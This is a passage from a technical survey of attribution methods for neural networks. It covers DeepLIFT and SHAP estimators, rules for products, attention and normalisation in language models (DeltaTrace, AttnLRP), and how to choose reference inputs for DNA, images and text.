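For models with thousands of features, the method in the same preprint adds up scores within groups, such as genes that belong to one biological pathway. If a gene belongs to several groups, a simple sum would count it more than once, so the method rescales the group scores to restore completeness. Genes outside every pathway go into a residual group.

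The 2022 paper calls the extended method G-DeepSHAP and acknowledges that it gives biased estimates of interventional Shapley values in exchange for speed. The preprint recommends it for debugging models and finding ideas to investigate. For high-stakes decisions, it suggests running more exact methods to completion or using inherently interpretable models. Lending decisions are also high-stakes, but no black-box estimator can run on a chain of models whose owners won't share them, so the preprint defends the approximation as the practical choice there.

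### Estimators that trade speed for accuracy

Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, or DASP, comes from the 2019 paper by Ancona and colleagues. It avoids chaining local Shapley values altogether. Its starting point is that a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to random groups of other features, with every group size counting equally. DASP estimates these averages without drawing any samples:

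1. Pick a feature and a group size k, from 0 to n − 1.
2. Treat the k other features that are present as a random draw, with the rest set to zero. Each weighted sum in the first layer then has a roughly normal distribution, and its mean and variance follow from the weights and the feature values.
3. Pass the mean and variance through the remaining layers, once with the chosen feature and once without it. Weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling all have formulas for this.
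4. Take the difference between the two mean outputs, and average it over all group sizes.

In ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3), each feature can join only one group of each size, so its SHAP value needs no approximation. Adding x₁ changes the output by 0 when the group is empty and by 1 when it contains x₂, and these average to 0.5.

With n features, DASP needs on the order of n² passes through the network, or K·n if it tries only K group sizes. That is far fewer than 2ⁿ but far more than DeepLIFT's single backward pass. Its results are still approximate because, as Chen, Covert and colleagues explain, it treats the inputs to each layer as independent, which is false for hidden units that share inputs. It also assumes a reference of zeros.

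Ancona and colleagues compared DASP with other methods on three networks, measuring the size of the errors and how well each method ranked the features. The first network predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, few enough to compute exact Shapley values from all 262,144 subsets. The second was trained on DNA sequences of 200 letters, and the third on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. For these two, they ran a sampling estimator until it converged and treated the result as the true Shapley values. DASP came closer to the Shapley values than DeepLIFT or integrated gradients on all three networks. Sampling eventually did better but needed many more runs of the network. On the DNA task, the best backpropagation method was again DeepLIFT with Rescale on the convolutional layers and RevealCancel on the fully connected layer.

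These results are also the most direct evidence here of DeepSHAP's bias on trained networks. Ancona and colleagues left DeepSHAP out of the comparison because it equals DeepLIFT's Rescale rule when both use a fixed reference of zeros. This equivalence holds for weighted sums and single-input nonlinearities, but the digit network also had max-pooling layers. For those layers, the 2017 definition of DeepSHAP uses Shapley values of the maximum, which could give different scores.

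*Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) changes the network instead of the estimator. It builds Shapley values into the model, so that a single forward pass produces them and training can also penalise undesirable explanations. According to Chen, Covert and colleagues, each hidden unit has only a few inputs, typically two to four, so its Shapley values take little computation. Networks with one hidden layer give exact scores but predict less accurately than deeper ones. The deeper networks combine Shapley values layer by layer, which biases their scores for the same reason as DeepSHAP's.

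*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes exact values for larger problems than before. It uses methods from neural-network verification, which proves limits on a network's output over a range of inputs. For each feature, the algorithm finds lower and upper limits on the feature's contribution to every group in a large collection. It then splits the collection by whether some other feature is present, and repeats until the limits meet. For x₁ in ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3), the contribution lies between 0 and 1 over all groups. After one split, it is exactly 0 without x₂ and exactly 1 with x₂. The two cases have equal weight, so the Shapley value is 0.5.

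The algorithm can stop early wherever the network behaves linearly, so it often examines only a small part of the 2ⁿ subsets. Boetius and colleagues computed exact values for networks with up to 25 features on tabular data, where the best existing enumeration method ran out of memory beyond 20. They got exact values in 34 seconds for a digit classifier whose image they divided into 64 blocks, and they bounded every score to within 10% of the network's output on a dataset with 60 features. Performance depends heavily on the network and the data, and the algorithm found no tight bounds for three datasets with fewer than 60 features.

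They also used the exact values to check black-box estimators. LeverageSHAP, which improves on Kernel SHAP's choice of subsets, had smaller errors than Kernel SHAP. TreeMSR, which fits a tree model to the payoffs and computes Shapley values from it, did well on some datasets and poorly on others. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists both ideas among recent advances, along with exact algorithms for models with special structure, such as graph neural networks. Comparing DeepSHAP's results with exact values could also measure its bias directly on networks with a few dozen features, where earlier researchers had to rely on long sampling runs.

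## Multiplication, attention and language models

The 2017 rules cover weighted sums, nonlinearities with one input, and maxima. Many networks also multiply one activation by another, and language models do so in every layer. The Linear rule doesn't apply to these products, because neither factor is a fixed weight. The Rescale rule doesn't apply either, because it gives all the credit to one input and a product has two.

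### Counting a joint change twice

Ancona and colleagues noticed that DeepLIFT loses completeness here, and gave this function as an example:

h = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂).

Between the reference (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), the first factor, a, rises from 0 to 2 and the second, b, from 0 to 1, so their product rises from 0 to 2. The Rescale rule handles each ReLU correctly, passing all of a's credit to x₁ and all of b's to x₂. The error arises at the product, whose derivative with respect to each factor is the current value of the other factor, which is 1 for a and 2 for b. Using these derivatives as multipliers gives scores of 2 × 1 = 2 for a and 1 × 2 = 2 for b. They sum to 4, although the output changed by only 2.

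The reason becomes clear if we write out the change in a product, with a₀ and b₀ as the reference values:

Δ(ab) = b₀·Δa + a₀·Δb + Δa·Δb.

The last term arises only because both factors changed. Derivatives taken at the input count it twice, once for each factor, and derivatives taken at the reference leave it out. Giving half of it to each factor restores the total, and is the same as multiplying each factor's change by the average of the other factor's two values:

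Δ(ab) = b̄·Δa + ā·Δb.

In the example, the averages are ā = 1 and b̄ = 0.5, so the scores are 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 1 × 1 = 1, which are the two factors' Shapley values. As with RevealCancel, this is one of several possible complete splits. Integrated gradients, for instance, give 4/3 and 2/3 here.

### Where networks multiply and couple activations

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory. It controls the memory with gates, which are sigmoid units whose outputs, between 0 and 1, multiply other activations:

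new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new candidate

output = output gate × tanh(new memory).

Suppose the forget gate goes from 0.5 on the reference to 0.9 on the input, and the old memory goes from 1 to 2. Their product rises by 1.3, from 0.5 to 1.8. Ordinary derivatives assign 0.8 to the gate and 0.9 to the memory, which is 0.4 too much in total. The equal split gives 0.6 and 0.7. An LSTM has three such products at every step, so the errors can build up over a long sequence. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT without a product rule did not give meaningful results on recurrent networks with gates.

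Most language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. An attention layer computes three more vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives an attention score. A softmax turns a position's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the values. Both the dot product and the weighted sum multiply activations together. The weighted sum looks like the sums in an ordinary layer, but its weights change with the input.

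The softmax makes each attention weight depend on the scores at every position. If two scores go from (0, 0) on the reference to (2.2, 0) on the input, the weights go from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.9, 0.1). The second weight falls by 0.4 even though its own score stayed the same, so a rule that compares each weight only with its own score can't account for the fall. The derivative at the input also underestimates the first weight's rise. The slope there is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and multiplying it by the score change of 2.2 gives only about 0.2 of the 0.4 rise.

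In a normalisation layer, each output depends on every entry of the input vector. Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and a common variant, RMS normalisation, divides by the root mean square. If a vector goes from (1, 1) to (7, 1), its root mean square rises from 1 to 5. The normalised vector goes from (1, 1) to (1.4, 0.2), and its second entry falls by 0.8 because the first entry of the input grew.

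Gradients do especially badly with layer normalisation. Doubling every entry of the input vector leaves the normalised vector unchanged, so the gradient×input scores for the input entries sum to almost exactly zero. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable.

### What software does without a rule

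DeepLIFT software typically replaces the gradient only for operations on a list. Other operations keep their ordinary gradients, and the program still returns scores. According to its documentation, Captum replaces gradients for only "a small set of non-linearities", and other kinds need separate support.

Captum's source code now handles more than that warning suggests. It intercepts many mathematical functions as the model calls them. It uses the equal split for multiplication and division, uses the average of the other matrix's two values for matrix products, and breaks a softmax down into exponentials, a sum and a division. According to a comment in the code, SHAP's DeepExplainer splits products in the same way. The intercepted functions don't include layer normalisation or PyTorch's single function that computes a whole attention layer, so direct calls to those still use the plain gradient.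 Captum also can't reach the sigmoid and tanh units inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM, so its developers suggest building a custom LSTM instead.

A user can detect a missing rule by checking completeness, which requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's output and its reference output. The SHAP library's DeepExplainer runs this check by default, whereas Captum returns the gap between the two values only on request.

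tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* shows how much a missing rule can matter. The model, BPNet, takes a DNA sequence of 2,114 letters and predicts where a protein called GATA2 binds. One of its outputs is a profile of 1,000 numbers. To get a single number to explain, the code multiplies each logit by its softmax probability and adds up the products. Both factors depend on the input, and the software had no rule for this step. Over 20 references, the gap between the scores' sum and the actual change in output ranged from 0.66 to 1.40. After the developers registered the step as a nonlinearity, every gap was below 0.000001.

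The faulty scores looked plausible. For a strong binding pattern, the faulty and corrected scores both highlighted the right letters, though the faulty ones were too large. Only the faulty scores highlighted a weaker version of the pattern, where the model's predicted profile had no clear peak. The Captum version in the test gave the same faulty scores without a warning.

tangermeme suggests treating gaps that are regularly above 0.01 as a sign of an unregistered operation, and gaps of 0.001 or less as rounding error. The check has to come before any averaging over references or adjustment of the scores. When the developers had Captum calculate the gap after a standard adjustment for DNA letters, it reported gaps of more than 2 even for correct scores.

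A rule can miss normalisation layers in the same way. *HiLRP* (2026), which applies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to image transformers, found that one widely used model library defines its own versions of these layers, so a rule attached to the standard version does not apply to them. The relevance of each token then sums to zero and the later scores are corrupt, but the program raises no error. HiLRP's code therefore stops if any normalisation layer runs without its rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) avoids lists of layer types by attaching LRP rules to the elementary operations that the automatic differentiation software records.

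A completeness check can reveal a missing rule, but it can't show that a rule divides credit sensibly. For example, tangermeme's fix gives each logit credit for the whole change in its own product, even though the softmax probability in that product depends on all 1,000 logits.

Captum's softmax rule can go wrong more visibly. Suppose two scores go from (0, 0) to (2.2, 0.01), so that the first weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, almost entirely because of the first score. For numerical stability, the code first subtracts the larger score from both, so they now go from (0, 0) to (0, −2.19). It then applies the Rescale rule to each score separately. The first shifted score hasn't changed, so the second score, which barely moved originally, gets all the credit, although the total is still correct.

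### DeltaTrace

DeltaTrace extends DeepLIFT's approach to whole language models. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, ask how much each token of a prompt supported or opposed a response that the model has already written. The method works as follows:

1. Store the response and keep it fixed. Its score F is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the response tokens before it.
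2. Run the model on the original prompt and the stored response.
3. Replace the prompt tokens under study with the end-of-sequence token, which normally marks where a text stops. Run the model again on this reference, with the same response.
4. Start from the difference ΔF between the two scores, and make one reverse pass through the network. At each operation, use a slope that reproduces the actual change between the two runs.
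5. For each token, multiply the change in each entry of its input vector by the slope that reached that entry, and add up the products.

The token scores add up to ΔF, by the same layer-by-layer argument as in DeepLIFT. A positive score means the token made the response more probable than the reference token did. Because the scores are additive, we can sum them over a name, a sentence or a passage.

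For a nonlinearity with one input, the slope is the Rescale slope, which Liang and colleagues call a secant slope. For attention, let P be the attention weights, V the values and Y = PV the output. The equal split then gives

ΔY = P̄·ΔV + ΔP·V̄,

where P̄ and V̄ are the averages over the two runs. The query-key products follow the same rule.

Suppose the weights go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), as before, and the two values go from (0, 0) to (10, 2). The output rises from 0 to 9.2. The average weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so the values contribute 0.7 × 10 = 7 and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The average values are 5 and 1, so the weights contribute 0.4 × 5 = 2 and −0.4 × 1 = −0.4. These four contributions sum to 9.2. Multiplying each change by the ordinary derivative at the input would give a total of 12.4.

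The softmax needs more care. The logarithm of a weight is its score minus a term that is the same for every position, the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. For each weight pᵢ with score zᵢ, DeltaTrace calculates ℓᵢ, the change in the weight divided by the change in its logarithm. The weights must still add up to 1 after the change, which fixes the change in the common term as the average of all the score changes, weighted by ℓ. Therefore

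Δpᵢ = ℓᵢ · (Δzᵢ − weighted average of Δz).

In the example, ℓ is 0.68 for the first weight and 0.25 for the second, and the weighted average is 1.61. The formula gives 0.68 × (2.2 − 1.61) = 0.4 and 0.25 × (0 − 1.61) = −0.4, matching the actual changes. The second score didn't change, so the first score gets the credit for both changes. Its total contribution through the weights is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6.

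RMS normalisation multiplies a vector by one over its root mean square, so the equal split applies again. DeltaTrace then traces the change in the root mean square back to the entries that caused it. When the vector changes from (1, 1) to (7, 1), the second output falls by 0.8, and DeltaTrace attributes all of that fall to the first entry.

The method also covers Gated DeltaNet, a layer that some newer models use in place of most of their attention layers. Like an LSTM, it keeps a running memory and uses gates to control what it keeps and writes. Each update multiplies several changing quantities. DeltaTrace divides the change among them twice, swapping the roles of the two runs the second time, and averages the results.

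The scores measure how masking prompt tokens affects the probability of a fixed response. We can't tell from them whether the model would have written a different answer without those tokens. If the response contains a chain of reasoning, that reasoning stays in place when the prompt is masked, so the final answer may remain probable simply because it still appears in the reasoning.

### DeltaTrace's results

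Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, using 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. In six tasks, the model must retrieve facts hidden in a long text, either the values of several keys or several values of one key. Four require following variable assignments. The other three are HotpotQA and MoreHopQA, which require combining facts from different places, and MATH, a set of math problems. Liang and colleagues compared seven methods, including AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, and FlashTrace, a method from earlier in 2026 that traces importance back from groups of response tokens.

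The two main measurements are a deletion test and evidence recall. The deletion test masks the highest-scoring tokens in 20 steps and records how fast the response's score drops. The area under the curve of that score, called RISE, is lower for a better ranking. Evidence recall is the share of the marked evidence that appears among a method's top-ranked tokens, with the cutoff set between 10% and 30% of all tokens. For HotpotQA, recall is the share of questions for which the method finds all the supporting facts.

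| Task | RISE: DeltaTrace | RISE: FlashTrace | RISE: AttnLRP | Recall: DeltaTrace | Recall: FlashTrace | Recall: AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve 2 keys | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.196 | 67.2% | 46.3% | 21.5% |
| Retrieve 4 keys | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.263 | 47.2% | 39.6% | 20.4% |
| Retrieve 8 keys | 0.429 | 0.352 | 0.377 | 13.6% | 7.7% | 7.6% |
| Retrieve 8 values of one key | 0.116 | 0.183 | 0.285 | 25.2% | 19.5% | 15.9% |
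| HotpotQA | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.155 | 85.4% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| MoreHopQA | 0.070 | 0.128 | 0.286 | – | – | – |
| MATH | 0.232 | 0.349 | 0.368 | – | – | – |

DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE on 10 of the 13 tasks. FlashTrace did better on the other three, which were the multi-key tasks, and AttnLRP also did better than DeltaTrace on the eight-key task. MAS, a second deletion measure, also takes into account whether the sizes of the attribution scores match the drop in the response's score. DeltaTrace had the best MAS on every task except the four-key and eight-key ones.

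Its recall was the highest on all ten retrieval and variable-tracking tasks. On the four variable-tracking tasks it averaged 87.8%, compared with 76.6% for FlashTrace and 79.0% for AttnLRP. AttnLRP had higher recall on HotpotQA, but only by one question out of 48.

The design of the deletion test somewhat favours DeltaTrace, because the test masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses as its reference, and measures the same log-probability that DeltaTrace divides up. Recall is a more independent test, although it assumes the model relied on the marked evidence. The two tests disagree on the multi-key tasks, where DeltaTrace found the most evidence but FlashTrace's ranking made the response's score fall faster. A recall of 13.6% on the eight-key task is weak, since choosing 10% of the tokens at random would recover about 10% of the evidence.

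Liang and colleagues compared only DeltaTrace and FlashTrace on Qwen3.5-9B, which mixes attention with Gated DeltaNet layers. DeltaTrace had the lower RISE on 9 of 13 tasks and the lower MAS on 12. Its recall was higher on every task with marked evidence, including HotpotQA, where it reached 95.8% against FlashTrace's 58.3%.

DeltaTrace took about as long as the fastest setting of FlashTrace. On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, it took 11.40 seconds in total and used 18.76 GB of memory at its peak, compared with 12.16 seconds and 21.49 GB for FlashTrace. These figures include both forward runs, and the memory figures also include the model itself. DeltaTrace recomputes attention weights in small blocks instead of storing the full table, so its extra memory grows in proportion to the length of the text. The arithmetic in the attention layers still grows with the square of the length.

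### AttnLRP's relevance rules

AttnLRP, like other forms of LRP, passes back the output value itself instead of a difference between two runs. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, add rules for the operations that earlier versions handled badly:

- **Products.** Each of the two factors gets half of the product's relevance. This is the Shapley split for a reference of zero.
- **Softmax.** The rule uses the derivative at the input. Whatever relevance this linear approximation doesn't assign to the scores goes to a constant, as if to a bias.
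- **Normalisation.** Each output passes all its relevance to the matching entry of the input vector, as if the divisor were a fixed number.

CP-LRP, an older method from *XAI for Transformers*, also treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the values. The table shows how the earlier example's attention output of 9.2 is divided.

| Method | First value | Second value | First weight | Second weight |
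|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaTrace | 7 | 0.6 | 2 | −0.4 |
| AttnLRP | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| CP-LRP | 9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows sum to 9.2, but AttnLRP must then pass the 4.6 assigned to the weights through the softmax. Its rule gives the first score 2.2 × (4.5 − 0.9 × 4.6), or about 0.8, and the second score 0. The remaining 3.8 goes to the constant. Achtibat and colleagues regard this 3.8 as preserved, because a softmax gives nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero. But it never reaches a token, so the tokens' relevance need not add up to the output. DeltaTrace sends 1.6 to the first score, with no loss.

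The normalisation rule involves a similar trade-off. Linearising layer normalisation at the input would send about 99% of the relevance to the constant term, so Achtibat and colleagues linearise it at zero instead. Relevance then passes through intact, but an entry gets no credit for shrinking the other outputs. When the vector goes from (1, 1) to (7, 1), only the first entry changes, but the second output's relevance still goes to the second entry.

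AttnLRP needs no reference input. It takes one forward and one backward pass, and also gives relevance scores for neurons inside the model. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to find a neuron in the small language model Phi-1.5 that favoured words about cold places. When they switched it off and amplified another neuron linked to sweets, the model's output placed ice bears in a candy store. Reference-based methods can also score hidden neurons, but the user has to choose a sensible reference.

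It is unsettled whether relevance should pass through the softmax. On Mixtral 8x7B, which contains extra softmax and product steps, AttnLRP's top-ranked token was part of the correct answer in 96% of questions, compared with 50% for CP-LRP. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* instead compared the scores with the effect of removing each token from film reviews. On short reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, it was 0.26 and 0.25. Removing one token at a time also misses redundant evidence, so neither test is decisive. Using plain gradients seems worse than either approach. In *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), sending plain gradients through the attention layers of an image transformer lowered a localisation score from 0.711 to 0.624.

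According to *Revisiting LRP*, LRP methods for transformers broke the conservation of relevance by ignoring the part of the network that encodes each token's position. DeltaTrace avoids this loss of relevance because positions are the same in both runs and so cancel, as biases do in DeepLIFT. But because they cancel, DeltaTrace can't credit a token's position for the response.

Both approaches depend on how a program groups its multiplications. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* gives the example x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), which equals 24. If the program multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, AttnLRP's equal split gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, they are 12, 6 and 6. Two versions of a small attention network computed the same function in different orders, and their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. For the product x₁x₂x₃ with a reference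 of zeros, DeltaTrace's averages also give 6, 6 and 12 or 12, 6 and 6, depending on the order, while the exact Shapley values are 8 for each input in either order.

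## Choosing the reference

The scores depend on the reference, even when the software has a correct rule for every operation. A different x′ changes both the total, F(x) − F(x′), and each feature's share of it. Completeness holds for any reference, so it can't help users choose one. In the 2018 forum thread *Queries on implementing DeepLIFT*, Shrikumar suggested as a rule of thumb that the reference should scramble the properties the user cares about and keep the rest.

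### Features that match the reference

DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and single-reference Shapley values all give a score of zero to a feature whose value equals its reference value. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients multiply by the feature's difference from the reference, which is zero. With Shapley values, switching the feature from its reference value to its actual value changes nothing, so all its marginal contributions are zero.

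A feature that equals its reference value gets a score of zero. This makes sense if the reference value means that the feature is absent, but often it doesn't. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is zero and the reference is all zeros, blood sugar gets a score of zero, although that level would be fatal. They also show an image classifier that recognises a killer whale, where the black parts of the whale get a score of zero if the reference is a black image.

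Chen and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a network that classified 75.56% of the test images correctly, then explained its predictions once with a single all-black reference and once with 1,000 random training images as the background set. Dark pixels got little of the credit with the black reference, even though the images contained many of them, but a large share with the training images. Integrated gradients and a sampling estimator of Shapley values showed the same bias against dark pixels.

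The low scores for black pixels follow from the arithmetic. It is less certain that the averaged scores are better, because that claim rests on how sensible the maps look, and nobody knows how much credit the dark pixels deserve. However, *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that averaging over training images with integrated gradients often overrates irrelevant background. A plausible reason is that a background pixel rarely has the same colour as the matching pixel in a random photograph, so the difference between them is almost never zero.

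### Comparing a patient with the right group

A background set can also be realistic but unsuited to the user's question. Chen and colleagues trained a network on health-survey data to predict whether a person would die within fifteen years, and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex accounted for much of the prediction, because that population includes many younger people and women. An epidemiologist would more likely compare him with other older men. When the background set contained only older men, his sex accounted for none of the prediction and his age for less of it. His physical activity accounted for much more, because older men are less active than the population as a whole.

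For example, suppose a linear model gives the log-odds of death as 0.1·age + 0.6·male − 0.5·activity, plus a constant (the numbers are made up). Each feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between the man's value and the group average.

| Feature | This man | Population average | Score | Older men's average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 74 | 50 | 2.4 | 69 | 0.5 |
| Male (1 or 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
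| Activity | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Total** | | | 2.7 | | −0.5 |

The prediction is the same in both cases, but it is high compared with the population and low compared with an older man. Sex gets a score of 0 in the second comparison because it can't explain a difference between two men, but the model may still use sex in its predictions.

To avoid picking the group by hand, Chen and colleagues use k-means, a standard algorithm that divides data into k clusters so that each point is close to its cluster's mean:

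1. Choose a few meaningful features that people can't change, such as age and sex.
2. Run k-means on the training data, using only those features. The mortality example has eight clusters.
3. Find the cluster whose mean is closest to the person on those features.
4. Use the members of that cluster as the background set.

They tested this on men aged 62 to 75 by replacing features with the average for older men, starting with the highest-scoring features. The clustered background set identified influential features substantially better than the general population did. But because the replacement values also came from older men, the test can only show that the clustered scores are better for comparing a man with other older men. Other purposes may need a different comparison. A public-health researcher might want to know why older men have a higher predicted risk than everyone else, and scores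 from this background set would largely leave out the reasons.

### Shuffled DNA

The choice of reference is most settled in genomics. A network usually receives DNA as four numbers per position, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. An all-zero reference is not a possible DNA sequence, because it has no letter at any position. The base-frequency reference that Shrikumar and colleagues used in 2017 is not a possible sequence either, because every position holds the expected frequencies of the four letters (0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3) rather than a single 1.

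The usual alternative is to shuffle the input sequence several times and average the scores over the shuffled copies. A dinucleotide shuffle rearranges the letters but keeps the number of each pair of neighbours. For example, AGACAT can become ACAGAT, because both contain the pairs AG, GA, AC, CA and AT once each. The shuffle breaks up longer patterns, such as GAC here. This fits Shrikumar's rule of thumb because the copies keep the sequence's general composition, which could affect the prediction by itself, but scramble the motifs that biologists are looking for. tangermeme gives a biological reason for preserving pairs, which is that cells can attach chemical tags called methyl groups where C and G are neighbours.

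The main evidence comes from Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models in Regulatory Genomics*. They took real 400-letter sequences from DNA regions accessible to proteins in five cell types and located the motifs. They shuffled the sequences and put the motifs back in their original places, so they knew where every motif was. For each cell type, they trained two networks and checked whether the highest-scoring positions lay inside motifs.

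DeepLIFT consistently did better with several shuffled references than with an all-zero or base-frequency reference. Adding more shuffles helped up to about 20, after which the gains tapered off. The choice of reference mattered more than whether DeepLIFT used Rescale on every layer or a mix of Rescale and RevealCancel.

This test probably favours shuffled references, because the researchers made the non-motif parts of their sequences by the same kind of shuffling. A shuffled reference therefore closely resembles the simulated background, but it may not resemble the background in real DNA as closely.

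The toolkit tangermeme uses dinucleotide shuffles as references by default (Schreiber 2026, *Tangermeme*). SHAP's *DeepExplainer Genomics Example* also uses them, and the study *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* uses 20 shuffled copies per sequence.

A single shuffle is not enough, because some letters match the original by chance and get a score of zero. With the base frequencies above, this would happen at about 26% of positions in a completely random sequence. In tangermeme's example, a sequence contains two copies of the same motif. With one shuffle, several positions inside the second copy scored zero. As the number of shuffles rose to 50, the two copies' scores became more alike, and each additional shuffle changed them less. The developer advises adding shuffles until the scores are stable.

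Users can also shuffle only part of a sequence and keep the rest fixed. The fixed part then scores zero by definition, and the other scores measure only what the shuffled part adds to the prediction.

According to tangermeme, a reference should ideally be biologically plausible, and the model shouldn't predict the activity of interest for it. Shuffling a sequence doesn't guarantee that the predicted activity will be absent, since a shuffle can create a motif by chance. *Base-pair resolution conservation data improves cell type specific sequence-to-expression prediction* instead uses 32 sequences that contain no transcription start site, the place where a cell begins to read a gene, to ensure low expression. Tangermeme's developer doubts that anyone knows the best reference, partly because there is no clear way to evaluate one.

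### Images

Photographs have no equivalent of the dinucleotide shuffle, and each common reference has a known drawback.

| Reference | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| One colour, such as black | Pixels of that colour score zero |
| The average training image | The network's output on it may differ from its average output |
| A blurred copy of the image | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit |
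| The valid image that differs most from the input | It still contains much of the original information |
| Random noise | Some pixels match by chance, so the user has to average over many samples |
| Random training images | Scores take more samples to settle and may overrate the background |

A black reference is easiest to justify when the background is black, as in the usual images of handwritten digits. Even then, it misses evidence from blank areas. Chen and colleagues found in an experiment that the empty centre of a handwritten zero helped the model recognise the digit. They point out that a reference in the background colour would have given the centre no credit.

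A blurred reference suits a user who cares more about shapes than colours. In the 2018 forum thread, Shrikumar describes a CIFAR-10 test in which a blurred reference made the outlines of objects stand out. The scores with a black reference were more confusing, possibly because they also reflected colour.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several of these references for integrated gradients on 1,000 images. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the score of the correct class fell. Training images and uniform random noise did better than most of the others. The blurred reference did equally well when the test also replaced pixels by blurring them, so the result depends partly on how the test removes information. In a second test, they replaced a box around the centre of the high-scoring area. All the references then did about equally well and only slightly better than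 random scores, and the researchers don't name a best one.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the replacement can also change which attribution method ranks best. In its tests of more than 15 methods on a standard image classifier, the ranking changed substantially with the replacement. The paper proves that this can happen even in a linear model. If the test sets features to zero, gradient×input is among the best methods, because each removal changes the output by the feature's weight times its value. If the test adds random noise instead, the plain gradient is among the best, because the size of the change no longer depends on the feature's value.

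Classifiers given images made entirely of replacement values still confidently predicted some class for most kinds of replacement. A supposedly neutral image can therefore contain evidence for a class, so the model's output on a reference is worth checking before using that reference.

### Shifting the input

A reference of zero can be ambiguous because its meaning depends on how the data encode each feature. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0. To compensate for a shift m, they replaced each first-layer bias b with b − w·m, where w is the unit's weights. This kept the first-layer sums the same, so the two networks had identical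 outputs and gradients.

Gradient×input and integrated gradients with a zero reference nevertheless gave different scores for the two networks. For example, take one pixel with a weight of 2 in a linear model:

| Pixel | Zero reference, first encoding | Zero reference, second encoding | Black reference, either encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Black | 0 | −2 | 0 |

A zero reference means black in the first encoding and white in the second. If the user chooses black in both encodings, the reference shifts with the data and the scores stay the same. The same problem arises in ordinary image software, which often subtracts the average colour before running the network, so an array of zeros represents that colour, not black.

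Kindermans and colleagues next added a checkered pattern to every image and again adjusted the biases to cancel it. A plain black reference no longer worked, and the checks appeared in the explanation. With a different pattern, they made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit without changing the network's prediction. Normalising the data to undo the shift would prevent this, but they warn that it wouldn't protect against every transformation.

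In both cases, the researchers added a pattern to the data but not to the reference. If they had added it to both, every difference from the reference would have stayed the same, and so would the scores from integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values. References drawn from the shifted data would include the pattern automatically. These experiments are therefore a good reason to define a reference by what it represents instead of by its numerical values, but they don't show that reference-based methods are unreliable in general.

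### Text

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested replacing each word's vector with zeros, which has the same ambiguity. Some language models add a position vector to each token's vector. Adding a constant to every token vector and subtracting it from every position vector leaves such a model's output unchanged, but a zero token vector then represents something else. Using an actual token from the model's vocabulary as the reference avoids this problem, because its vector shifts with the others.

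Which token to use depends on how the model was trained:

- **Mask token.** Some models, such as BERT, learn by filling in hidden words, and a mask token marks each gap. It is a natural way to represent a missing word. However, BERT's training hid only about 15% of the tokens at a time, so a fully masked text is still unusual.
- **Padding token.** This fills out short texts so that software can process several texts of different lengths together. Models normally ignore padding. If the user makes it visible, the model may have learned nothing useful about it. If the user hides it in the reference run only, part of the change in output comes from the hiding itself, and DeepLIFT can't assign that part to a word's vector.
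- **End-of-sequence token.** Many models that write text have no mask token, and DeltaTrace uses this one instead. A long row of end markers is also unlike normal text.

Kindermans and colleagues add that misleading explanations are harder to spot in text and audio than in images. Readers can easily see that an explanation is wrong if it shows a cat drawn over a digit, but a wrong set of word scores may look reasonable.

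### Unrealistic mixed inputs

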